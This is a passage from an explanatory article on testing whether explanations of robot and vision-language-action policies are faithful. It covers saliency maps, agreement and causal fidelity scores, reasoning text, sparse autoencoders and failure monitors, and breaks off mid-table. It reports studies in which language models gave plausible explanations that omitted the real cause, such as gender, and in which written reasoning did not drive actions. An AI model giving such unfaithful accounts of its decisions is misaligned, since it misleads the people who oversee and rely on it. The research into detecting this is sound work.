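| Attention, early layers | 35.4% | 22.8% | 41.5% | 56.0% |
| Attention, all layers | 43.6% | 9.0% | 54.2% | 17.0% |
| GRAF-VLA | 18.8% | 47.8% | 59.5% | 37.0% |

All three maps found patches that the policy needed, because hiding them did far more damage than hiding random ones. But on Meta-World, a robot that saw only the patches with the most attention across all layers did no better than one that saw random patches. Attention from the early layers alone was much more informative, and on LIBERO it beat GRAF-VLA in both of these tests. GRAF-VLA matched or beat it only when at least half the image was visible. The comparison somewhat favoured GRAF-VLA, because Agrawal and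 colleagues tuned its settings on the same kind of test but left the attention method at its published settings.

Even the tested maps contained highlights that were hard to interpret. Some highlighted the corners of the image, which contained nothing relevant to the task. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to the known tendency of image networks to store information about the whole scene in patches with little content of their own. An engineer who didn't know this might look for a distracting object in the corner. In another run, the robot had to put a bowl on a plate, but the map at first highlighted a bottle. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the model may have treated the bottle as an obstacle. Atrey and colleagues tested this kind of claim in Breakout, and moving the bottle out of the arm's way would test it here.

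Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, compared where two VLAs attend with what they depend on, also in simulation. In OpenVLA, the image patch with the most attention lay on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time during long, two-part tasks. Blocking all attention from the action to the image reduced success from 58% to 1% on these tasks, but only from 75.5% to 44% on a set of tasks about spatial relations. Blocking attention to the text prompt reduced success to zero on every set. Some information from the image probably enters OpenVLA's internal representation of the prompt and reaches the actions from there. A heatmap of attention from the action to the image would not show this route.

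Hiding parts of the image revealed another mismatch. OpenVLA's success rate fell by an average of 48 points when Shi and colleagues hid the target object and by 69 points when they hid the robot's body. A user who saw a heatmap centred on both would not guess that the model depended more on the robot's body than on the target object.

Attention can also give the false impression that a model is following instructions. When π0.5 had to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, its attention moved from the stove to the pot at about the right time. But when Shi and colleagues changed the object named in an instruction, the models often kept to the original task. The shift in attention may therefore reflect a sequence learned from demonstrations more than the instruction.

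Hiding parts of the image makes hundreds of runs fail, which is easy to do in simulation but slow and possibly dangerous with a real arm. Maps from physical robots mostly serve as illustrations. In *Premover* (2026), maps from a real robot often spread beyond the target object to nearby handles, lids and contact surfaces. This could mean that the model has learned where to take hold of things, or only that the map is imprecise, and the pictures alone don't show which is true.

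### Drawing the policy itself

Developers can also draw the policy, or a simplified copy of it, as a diagram. The workshop robot's decision tree has questions about people, the battery and the part, in that order, and it matches all eight rows of the robot's log. A manager can see the whole rule at once in the drawing. However, a reader may assume that the top question has the most influence on the robot's decisions. A tree that begins with the battery can match the same eight rows, so the order of the questions comes from whoever drew the tree, or from the algorithm that built it. For larger policies, a tree with hundreds of branches will usually copy a complicated network more accurately than one that fits on a page, but it is harder to read.

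A state graph is better at showing how behaviour unfolds. A program sorts the logged states into groups, draws each group as a circle and joins the circles with arrows. It labels each arrow with the share of cases in which the robot went from one group to the next. If the robot entered "waiting" 200 times, resumed driving 190 times and called for help ten times, the arrows are labelled 95% and 5%. The corridor fault, in which a robot keeps switching between two routes, would stand out as two circles joined by arrows with high percentages in both directions.

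The grouping determines what a reader can learn. Suppose "waiting" includes both times when a person was in the way and times when the robot was lost. The 5% of cases where the robot calls for help then look random, although it may call every time it is lost and only then. Splitting the "waiting" circle in two would show this, but only if the log records the robot's uncertainty about its position.

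A picture of where the robot is about to go is more useful to bystanders than either diagram. Sakai and Nagai mention research that displays a robot's intended behaviour by projection or augmented reality, which answers the question "What are you going to do?" Anyone can check such a picture seconds later by watching the robot. The picture doesn't show why the robot is making the movement, and the plan may change. In the Meta-World tests, Evo-1 predicted 50 movements at a time but carried out only the first 15 before taking a new image and planning again. A drawing of the full prediction would include 35 movements that the robot might never make.

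## How is fidelity to the policy tested?

A robot can act as its explanation would lead people to expect, but for a different reason, so watching it cannot show whether the stated reason is true. The easiest check is to count how often the explanation and the policy lead to the same action. Stronger checks are to change the supposed cause and see whether the action changes too, or to measure whether the explanation helps someone predict what the policy will do in new situations.

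### Counting agreement

Suppose an explanation implies an action e(s) in every state s, and a tester draws states from a distribution D, such as the robot's log. *Agreement fidelity* is the share of those states in which the implied action equals the policy's:

F = P(e(s) = π(s)), with s drawn from D

In an example log of 1,000 steps from the supply robot, a person is near in 20 steps. The robot stops in 12 of those 20 and never stops otherwise. Its explanation is "I stop when a person is near."

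| Logged steps | Robot stopped | Robot drove on | Steps that match the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person near (20) | 12 | 8 | 12 (60%) |
| Nobody near (980) | 0 | 980 | 980 (100%) |
| All (1,000) | 12 | 988 | 992 (99.2%) |

The 99.2% comes almost entirely from steps where the robot drove along an empty corridor. The statement "I never stop" would score 98.8% on the same log. Only the 20 steps matter to a worker about to walk in front of the robot. The explanation is wrong in 8 of them, and the robot kept going each time.

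The score also depends on where the states come from. The same robot and explanation would score 80% in a ward at visiting time, when a person is near in half of all steps. An agreement figure therefore means little without the distribution of states it was measured on. For instance, Terra and colleagues converted sentences back into rules and got 80% agreement on the log they had written the sentences from.

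The score also depends on the wording. The calculation takes "when" to mean "whenever, and only when". If it means just "whenever", the explanation gives no prediction for the 980 empty steps, and the score is 60%. "I stop only when a person is near" is true of every step in the log, because it doesn't imply that the robot stops whenever a person is near.

Twenty steps is also a very small sample. Even if the steps were independent, the 95% interval around 60% would run from about 39% to 78%. Consecutive steps are not independent, and all 20 may come from two or three encounters.

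If a policy chooses its actions partly at random, an explanation can't predict all of them. For example, if the policy stops with probability 0.9 in some state, an explanation that always predicts a stop there will match it only about 90% of the time. For an arm that can move by any amount, exact matches almost never occur, so the tester has to choose a tolerance, such as one centimetre.

### The right action for the wrong reason

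Even if an explanation matched all of a policy's outputs, it might give the wrong reason for them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of software that American judges use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a surrogate model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. Its explanation, "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", would fit the outputs but misdescribe how the original model computed them.

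Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, separates two requirements that this example pulls apart. Under the "map" rule, the explanation must give the same output as the model for every input, which is perfect agreement. Under the "elimination" rule, a tester removes from the input whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant, and the model must still make the same decision:

b(X − Y) = b(X), for every set Y of supposedly irrelevant features

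One way to test an explanation is to remove the information it doesn't mention and check whether the policy still makes the same decision. For example, "I stopped because a person was near" implies that the robot's uncertainty about its position didn't affect the decision. If the policy would have driven on without that uncertainty, the explanation leaves out something the decision depended on. Agrawal and colleagues did something similar with images when they hid everything except the patches a heatmap ranked highest.

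### Changing the named cause

Elimination changes what the explanation leaves out. A tester can also change only the cause it names and rerun the policy. Suppose this gives the following results for the supply robot's stop:

| State given to the policy | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|
| As recorded, with a person near and high uncertainty | 0.90 |
| Person removed | 0.88 |
| Uncertainty lowered | 0.10 |

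The person made almost no difference, so "I stopped because a person was near" is false of the policy, although it fits the log.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this kind of comparison into a score for language models. They define the causal effect of a concept C in a question x as the average change in the model's answers when C takes other values:

CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D_KL( P(answer | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

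D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. For the supply robot, it is about 0.002 for the person and 1.76 for the uncertainty. Matton and colleagues then count how often the model's explanations cite each concept. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often they are cited, so it is high when explanations mostly cite the concepts with large effects. If the robot's explanations nearly always cited the person and never the uncertainty, the score would be the lowest possible.

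In one example, researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, personality and age. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned gender, and each would have seemed reasonable on its own, so the pattern was visible only after the swap.

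These tests share some weaknesses with saliency maps made by blurring. A policy with two sufficient reasons to stop will still stop if the tester removes only one, and a policy may react to the edit itself rather than to the missing reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, and that a missing comma can change an answer.

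A tester can paint a person out of a camera image to see whether a VLA's actions change, and two controls help interpret the result. Running the policy repeatedly on the original image shows how much its actions vary without any edit, and painting out an irrelevant object of the same size shows how much the editing itself affects them. On a physical robot, the tester would have to recreate the scene without the person, which is slow and never quite exact.

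### Predicting what the model does next

If an explanation contains the real reason for a decision, it should help an observer predict what happens when the circumstances change. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers pass this test. It works as follows:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
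2. The researchers find a similar case in the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. A model acting as predictor sees the answer and predicts what the first model will say about the new case.
4. The predictor tries again with the explanation.
5. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Their measure is the *normalized simulatability gain*, the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

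NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the number of wrong predictions the explanation removes, minus any it adds, as a share of the original errors, so easy cases cannot inflate it. On the supply robot's log, someone who always predicts "drives on" makes 12 errors. Given the explanation "I stop when a person is near", they make 8. The gain is a third, whether or not the 980 empty steps are counted.

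Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Five models, including some of the 18, made the predictions. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, with gains of 11% to 37%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice, but these errors accounted for less than half of the shortfall in the two models checked.

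A high gain does not prove that an explanation came from the model's own reasoning. As a control, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. By those figures, the unrelated models' explanations produced around nine-tenths of the gain. A language model with no access to a robot's policy might likewise help people predict the robot quite well. In Zhang and colleagues' search-and-rescue game, GPT-4 predicted many moves correctly even from explanations that misdescribed the agent's strategy.

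The averages also don't show how badly some explanations fail. Depending on the model, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. With the genders reversed, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

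People may gain less from explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, first without and then with its explanation of its answer to the original question. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Explanations helped when they included a criterion that also applied to the altered question. Sometimes, though, a convincing detail led a participant to abandon a correct guess.

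The result also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Accuracy rose by six points when they added background facts, and fell by two when GPT-3.5 wrote the variants. A developer who tests a robot's explanations can also choose easy or hard cases, so they need to choose the cases before seeing the results. The language model that Hong and Roth used as a judge was not an adequate substitute for human participants in this study. It made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time, on questions with two possible answers.

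### Reasons written before the action

Embodied reasoning is text that a robot model writes before or alongside its action. A driving model might write that a fallen tree blocks the lane and then steer around it. Because the text comes first, it looks more trustworthy than an explanation produced afterwards, but the order proves little. The model computes the action from the text and the camera image together:

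π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) · π(z | o)

Here o is the observation, z is the text and a is the action. The network could compute the action from the image alone, in which case the text would be a rationalisation written before the action.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. They define the second in causal terms. If someone overwrites one step of the text, the action must change exactly as the new text implies, and nothing may reach the action by another route:

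p(a | do(zₖ = z′), o, earlier text) = average of p(a | last step of text), over the text that follows from z′

The symbol "do" means someone sets the text to z′ instead of letting the model write it. For example, overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" must produce a right turn, even if the image would have led the model to keep its lane.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict for any practical robot. "Turn right" doesn't include the position of the kerb, so a car couldn't steer safely by the text alone. A workable definition would require the text to determine the manoeuvre and leave the details to the image.

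Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions impractical to train on directly, so they use five consistency checks instead. Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification for its next move and the name of a manoeuvre, then outputs a path.

| What the check compares | A failure, in the case of the fallen tree |
|---|---|
| Image and description | The model writes that the road is clear |
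| Description and justification | It reports the tree, then justifies speeding up |
| Justification and manoeuvre | It writes that it must leave the lane, then picks "keep lane" |
| Manoeuvre and path | It picks "change lane", but the path goes straight |
| Justification and path | It justifies passing the tree, but the path changes lane too late |

The last check catches paths that fit the name of the manoeuvre and not the reason for it.

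Foutter and colleagues prove that a causally faithful model would pass every check, because each step would follow from the one before. But passing doesn't show that a model is faithful, because it could choose its path from the image and separately write a sensible explanation. The supply robot would pass all five checks with "a person is ahead, so I should give way, so I stop" even if it had stopped because it was lost.

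The proof also assumes that each step follows sensibly from the last. Suppose a robot mistakes a reflection for a person, writes "person ahead" and stops because of what it wrote. The text fails the check against the image even though it caused the stop. That check therefore penalises errors of perception as well as unfaithful reasoning.

### What the driving results show

Foutter and colleagues began with Alpamayo, a family of VLAs for driving. On 200 samples, they compared a version trained only on demonstrations to one trained further with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed and whether each text matched the scene. The researchers also recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

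The further training improved steering most reliably when it also improved the text, but it often improved the path even when the text stayed the same or got worse. This suggests that the text and the driving are loosely linked. It can't show that the text has no effect on the driving, because a model could also get better at carrying out the same plan.

The researchers then built Pinocchio, a model that scores texts on the five checks, and used its scores, along with driving accuracy, as a reward. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied Pinocchio's training labels. On a sample of 100 texts, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. The table gives results for about 20,000 recorded scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States.

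| Reward in the further training | Error of the path (lower is better) | Description fits the image | Path fits the justification | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.12 | 48.0% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Accurate path only | 4.17 | 51.7% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| A judge compares the text with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 76.9% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Pinocchio's checks and an accurate path | 4.32 | 69.2% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

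The paper's headline gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences (61.4% against 57.5% and 43.4%). Pinocchio did better than the judge at matching text to path, but its descriptions fitted the image less often.

Gemini also scored these results, so part of the improvement may come from training the model to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. Nearly four in ten outputs still failed, even though a model could pass these checks by giving plausible explanations that don't reflect how the policy chose its actions.

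A smaller experiment came closer to a causal test. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model responded correctly in both text and path, with the path attributed to the hazard, in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo. The researchers call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of about two scenes could easily be chance.

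In the same experiment, the model's path responded appropriately to the hazard in 31.8% of the scenes, or about 21. In roughly 16 of those, the text did not properly explain the response. The hazard seems to have influenced the path without going through the stated reasons, although Gemini also made these judgements and none of the models had trained on generated images. In all of these tests, the models planned paths for recorded or edited scenes, and no car drove them.

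### Plans that the robot does not carry out

A model's text can also fail to predict its actions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a VLA to write a plan before acting, listing the steps, what it has done so far and what it needs to do next. In the LIBERO simulations, the plans were always correct on familiar tasks. Most failures came from the actions. For example, the model might write that it needs to pick up the soup but grasp the cream cheese instead.

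Wu and colleagues define faithfulness by outcome, as whether the robot's actions bring about what the text describes. Their method, SEAL, enforces this while the robot runs:

1. The VLA writes the next step of its plan.
2. It generates ten candidate series of actions for that step.
3. A simulator works out how each would end.
4. GPT-4o compares the final image with the plan.
5. The robot carries out the first candidate that passes.

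SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of attempts at familiar tasks. It beat the other methods by up to 15% on new combinations of familiar skills. When the researchers changed the camera angle and background, its success rate fell to 45%, still more than 17 points above the next best method.

The selection step also gives the written plan a causal role that it may have lacked inside the network, because GPT-4o would have approved different actions if the plan had been different. The plan still doesn't explain why the model chose the soup first. The method also needs at least one good candidate among the ten and an accurate forecast of each. In these tests, the forecasts came from copies of the simulator the robot was acting in. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, which makes mistakes.

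SEAL makes a robot more likely to carry out its stated plan, which helps an operator who reads "now I need to pick up the soup" and wants to know whether that will happen. But if the robot knocks over a glass on the way, an investigator needs to know why, and even a plan that the robot carried out correctly may not include the cause.

### The case for readable policies

Rudin concludes from the problem of fidelity that people should use readable models in high-stakes work instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin argues that explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched everything the model computes would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation is wrong somewhere, and its users can't tell where. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, someone who can't identify the other 10% has no reason to trust the explanation or the model.

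An opaque model with an explainer also gives engineers two systems to debug instead of one. Rudin argues that readable models are often just as accurate as opaque ones. COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts, uses more than 130 factors. A model with three if-then rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, predicted rearrest about equally well on data from one Florida county. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when a readable one performs as well. A weaker version of the proposal would require developers of opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are.

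The evidence that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones comes mostly from tables of meaningful features. Some robot decisions can be put in that form. For example, whether to stop can depend on a distance, a speed and an uncertainty. An engineer can write that rule by hand and leave the choice of route to a network, and the explanation of a stop could then quote the rule that caused it. Grasping an unfamiliar object from camera images doesn't fit that form. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she expects that developers can build some readability into those networks too. Under her proposal, an opaque policy would remain acceptable wherever no readable one matched it.

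The argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against a surrogate model meant to replace the whole policy. An explanation of why a robot stopped once only has to be right about that decision. For example, "It would have driven on if its position had been certain" can be entirely true without reproducing the rest of the network, and an engineer can test it by rerunning the policy with the position uncertainty removed.

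### Faithful enough for what?

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an approximate explanation can still be useful. Human experts often give reasons that don't match the process behind their judgements, and people rely on them anyway. In one experiment the paper cites, radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when a highlighted image accompanied the AI's output. They more often followed the AI when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. But Hatherley and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations increased overreliance or made people and AI perform worse together, and they do not regard explanations as a complete solution.

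The radiologists could examine the X-ray themselves and correct for a misleading highlight. A worker deciding whether to step in front of a robot has a second or two and cannot inspect the policy. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that explanations should be judged partly by their practical value, but it also says that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon".

Sullivan suggests that an inaccuracy is acceptable if it doesn't distort the answer to the question being asked. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted, which is harmless at low pressure because the interactions barely affect the result. By contrast, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the health institute responsible for the model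 later removed the assumption.

By this standard, Sullivan finds that popular methods for ranking a model's features by importance often fail. The best method in one comparison agreed with the model only about 85% of the time, and other researchers have hidden the most important feature from such methods. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested these methods for elimination. To call an explanation "faithful enough", a tester therefore has to name its purpose first and then check the states and causes that matter for that purpose.

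The supply robot's explanation, "I stop when a person is near", is good enough for some uses but not others. A manager using it to estimate delays would expect the robot to stop in 20 steps, when it stopped in only 12, but the difference may not matter if the schedule has some slack. An engineer could not learn from it how the 12 stops differ from the 8 times the robot drove on. The explanation is dangerous for the worker in the corridor, who would have expected the robot to stop those 8 times too. "I may not stop for you" would be safer, although a rule that predicts no stops has a slightly lower agreement score.

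A claim that the robot stops for people needs to be tested on encounters with people. To be 95% confident that the robot fails to stop in less than 1% of encounters, a tester would need about 300 independent encounters without a failure. A log of 1,000 steps with a person nearby in only 20 of them has far too few encounters, however often the explanation and the policy agree overall.

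## Can an explanation be read from the network's internals?

A network's internal activity may show things that an outside recording cannot. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, for example, the activity might show whether the policy's estimate of the bowl's position was wrong or the policy started closing the gripper too soon. Anyone who has a copy of the network can log this activity, but someone has to work out what its thousands of unlabelled numbers per step represent.

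### Why single neurons are hard to name

A VLA handles its input and output as tokens. A token is a patch of the camera image, a word of the instruction or a part of the next action. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters, each list has 4,096 numbers.

It would be convenient if one of those numbers stood for "the gripper is near the bowl". But a network usually represents more facts than it has numbers in a list, so it stores each fact as a pattern across many numbers, and the patterns overlap. Researchers call this superposition. In the following made-up example, two numbers carry three facts:

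| Fact | Pattern |
|---|---|
| The gripper is near the bowl | (1, 0) |
| The gripper is about to close | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| The arm is about to go down | (−0.5, −0.87) |

Neither number has a meaning of its own. If the first is −0.5, the gripper may be about to close or the arm about to go down, and an engineer needs both numbers to tell which.

Some neurons can still be linked to words, because VLAs are built on language models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) studied neurons that each add a fixed pattern to the activation, and converted each pattern into a ranking of words. They forced groups of neurons with related words to be active. On a real arm carrying a toy penguin, the "low" group produced the lowest paths, but the "high" group made little difference. In the speed test, the "slow" group shortened the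 movements that the model proposed, but the arm carried out only the unmodified movements. Häon and colleagues also found that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of learned patterns, called features:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ is the pattern of feature i, αᵢ is how strongly it is active (zero or more), b is a constant and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimises

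L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity term, penalises feature activity so that only a few features are active at once. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The sparsity term is needed because many combinations of features can rebuild the same activation. In the example, (−0.5, 0.87) is "about to close" at strength 1, but because the three patterns add up to zero, strengths of 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5 rebuild it equally well. The sparsity term is λ for the first combination and 2.5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which has only one active feature.

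*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that features found with sparse autoencoders were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. In robot policies, an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations can be nearly perfect by a standard measure and still lose information the policy needs. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, replaced OpenVLA's activations with reconstructions while the policy ran in simulation. At layer 16, the reconstruction kept 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero.

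The supervised alternative is a linear probe, which is trained on frames labelled with a fact to find the weighted sum of an activation's numbers that best predicts that fact. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, studies how well such linear methods can separate features relevant to a VLA's actions. A probe finds only what someone has labelled, and an accurate probe doesn't show that the policy uses the fact. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used VLAs' activations to distinguish types of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told the VLA π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 simulated runs.

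### From activations to a failure note

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, turn internal activity into a written failure note. Their method, MIND, leaves the policy unchanged and has six steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on recorded activations from one layer, treating each token separately.
2. Try to name each feature from a fixed list of concepts. Some concern the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others the next action, such as "gripper closing next". Keep a name only if it also fits episodes that played no part in choosing it.
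3. For features named after an action, force the feature to a high value while the policy runs, and see whether the robot acts accordingly. This is called clamping.
4. During a run, log which named features are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off. Combine these numbers into a failure score, and raise an alarm if it stays above a threshold for three frames.
5. Split the score into the contribution of each concept.
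6. Give this record to a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which writes a short note without seeing any images.

The naming rule uses precision and recall. Suppose a feature is active in 200 frames and the gripper closes next in 186 of them. The precision of the name "gripper closing next" is 186/200, or 93%. If the gripper closes next in 600 frames in all, the recall is 186/600, or 31%. Ahmed and colleagues require at least 90% precision, 5% recall and 50 activations. If several concepts qualify, they choose the one with the highest recall. For OpenVLA, they repeated the test on unseen starting positions and on an unseen task. No single neuron passed, nor did any feature from an untrained copy of the network.

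Because the recall requirement is low, an inactive feature is hard to interpret. A feature with 5% recall is inactive in 95% of the frames where its concept is true, so its inactivity is weak evidence that the policy does not represent the concept. It helps that several features can share a name, but a note that the policy "never represented" something is still less reliable than a note that it did.

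The score is a weighted sum, so it splits exactly:

s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here zⱼ is one of the logged numbers, wⱼ is its weight, and z̄ⱼ and s̄ are averages over successful runs. Suppose "bowl grasped" is active 60% of the time in successful runs and has a weight of −2. If it is never active in the current run, it adds −2 × (0 − 0.6) = 1.2 to the score.

### The gripper that closes early

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot reaching for a black bowl. In a simplified version with six features, the arm is still coming down when the values are:

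| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Arm approaching the bowl | 0.8 |
| Gripper near the bowl | 0 |
| Gripper closing next | 1.2 |
| Bowl grasped | 0 |
| Bowl lifted | 0 |
| Arm going down next | 0.5 |

The gripper is about to close, but the "gripper near the bowl" feature is inactive. If the policy had wrongly estimated that the bowl was within reach, that feature should have been active as well. MIND would therefore report an early decision to close rather than a poor estimate of the bowl's position.

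This reasoning works only if that feature reflects the policy's estimate of the bowl's position, which may differ from the true position. The naming rule cannot ensure this, because it selects features that agree with the true positions in the simulator. If the policy's estimate was wrong and the feature became active too soon, the rule would count that as an error in the name.

The results were less clear for a recorded OpenVLA failure, where the alarm came 32 steps after the attempt had started to go wrong. The largest contribution, 32%, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, which gives an engineer little to act on. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30%. According to the note, the policy "decided to close the gripper five times", and no feature for a grasped bowl was ever active.

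### What clamping shows

Ahmed and colleagues clamped features at 1.5 times their highest recorded value and measured the share of steps in which the policy's action went in a given direction. In 12 of 14 tests on OpenVLA, that share rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Clamping other features just as strongly barely changed it. The 14 tests covered seven movements, most of them repeated in two or three sets of simulated tasks. The table shows two of these tests and two on π0.5. In the table, x is one of the arm's horizontal axes.

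| Policy and name of the clamped feature | Direction measured | No clamp | Feature clamped | Other features clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, "move up" | Up | 14% | 100% | 13% |
| OpenVLA, "move down" | Down | 35% | 54% | 20% |
| π0.5, "move +x" | +x | 36% | 6% | 48% |
| π0.5, "move −x" (too imprecise to pass the naming rule) | +x | 36% | 100% | 22% |

On π0.5 the effect was reversed. Increasing the feature that accurately predicted movement along +x pushed the arm the other way. A signal can predict a result even when forcing the signal up has the opposite effect. For example, a high reading on a thermostat's thermometer goes with a warm room, but warming the thermometer by hand turns the heating off and makes the room colder.

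To trace the reversal, Ahmed and colleagues calculated the gradient, the change in the activation that would most increase movement along +x. The predictive features all pointed partly against it, with cosines between −0.08 and −0.26, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. Probes trained on labelled data did too, so the autoencoder was not the cause. π0.5 produces movements by repeatedly correcting a rough draft, so a feature that registers a large +x movement in the draft could lead later layers to reduce it. This is one possible reason for the reversal, but the experiments do not establish it.

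The "move +x" feature therefore reliably predicts what π0.5 will do next, but it would be wrong to explain the movement by saying that the feature caused it. A developer who increased the feature's activation to correct a robot that wasn't reaching far enough could make the error worse.

Switching features off gives less specific evidence. Jin and colleagues selected features whose activity changed at key moments in the arm's movement. Setting one of them to zero reduced OpenVLA's success from 68% to 49% on average, while zeroing random features made no difference. In the part of π0.5 that generates movements, zeroing a single high-ranked feature usually reduced success to almost nothing. These failures show that the policy depends on the features, but they don't identify what the features represent, because a robot can fail for many reasons. Jin and colleagues accept that the meaning of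 individual features "remains unclear". One randomly chosen feature made the robot lift a bowl about 6 cm higher without failing the task, so even a clear effect should be compared with the effects of random features.

A null result is also ambiguous, because other features may carry the same information as the one removed. In Grant and colleagues' simulations, removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, which they attribute to this redundancy.

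### How well the named features detect failures

A failure monitor gives each run a score, and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate failures from successes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold.

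Ahmed and colleagues compared a monitor that uses only named features with one that uses the full activation:

| Policy and task | Full activation | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three sets of simulated tasks | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.00 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated pot lifting | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| LingBot-VLA, simulated bell pressing | 0.63 | 0.72 |
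| π0.5 on a real arm, pot and lid on a stove | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5 on a real arm, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The π0.5 simulation test had 77 failures and 88 successes, which makes 6,776 pairs of one failure and one success. An AUROC of 0.991 means the monitor ranked about 61 of these pairs wrongly, compared with about 81 at 0.988. The difference is well within the margin of error. At the chosen thresholds, the named features caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, while the full activation caught 95% with 6%. Restricting the monitor to named features therefore did not reduce accuracy in this test.

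However, the best detection result, 0.991, comes from a monitor based on a decision tree. The exact split into concepts, which gives the simplest explanation of an alarm, applies only to the linear version.

LingBot-VLA's scores are low partly because its monitors used only the opening frames. Most of the pot-lifting failures happened later, after both arms had grasped the pot.

On the real arm, neither monitor was reliably better than chance. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so there was little of the failure to detect. Another version of the monitor reached 0.84 on the stove task and detected 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. But it was the best of several versions scored on the same 19 attempts, so the 0.84 is probably too high.

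### A note can match the record and still misdiagnose the failure

On OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and movement matched the record of named features it was given. This shows that the model added few hallucinations, but not that the record contained the reason for the failure.

Ahmed and colleagues also checked whether each note identified the right type of failure, such as never grasping the object or grasping it but not placing it. They compared the language model with a fixed rule that used the same record.

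| Setting | Right type, language model | Right type, fixed rule |
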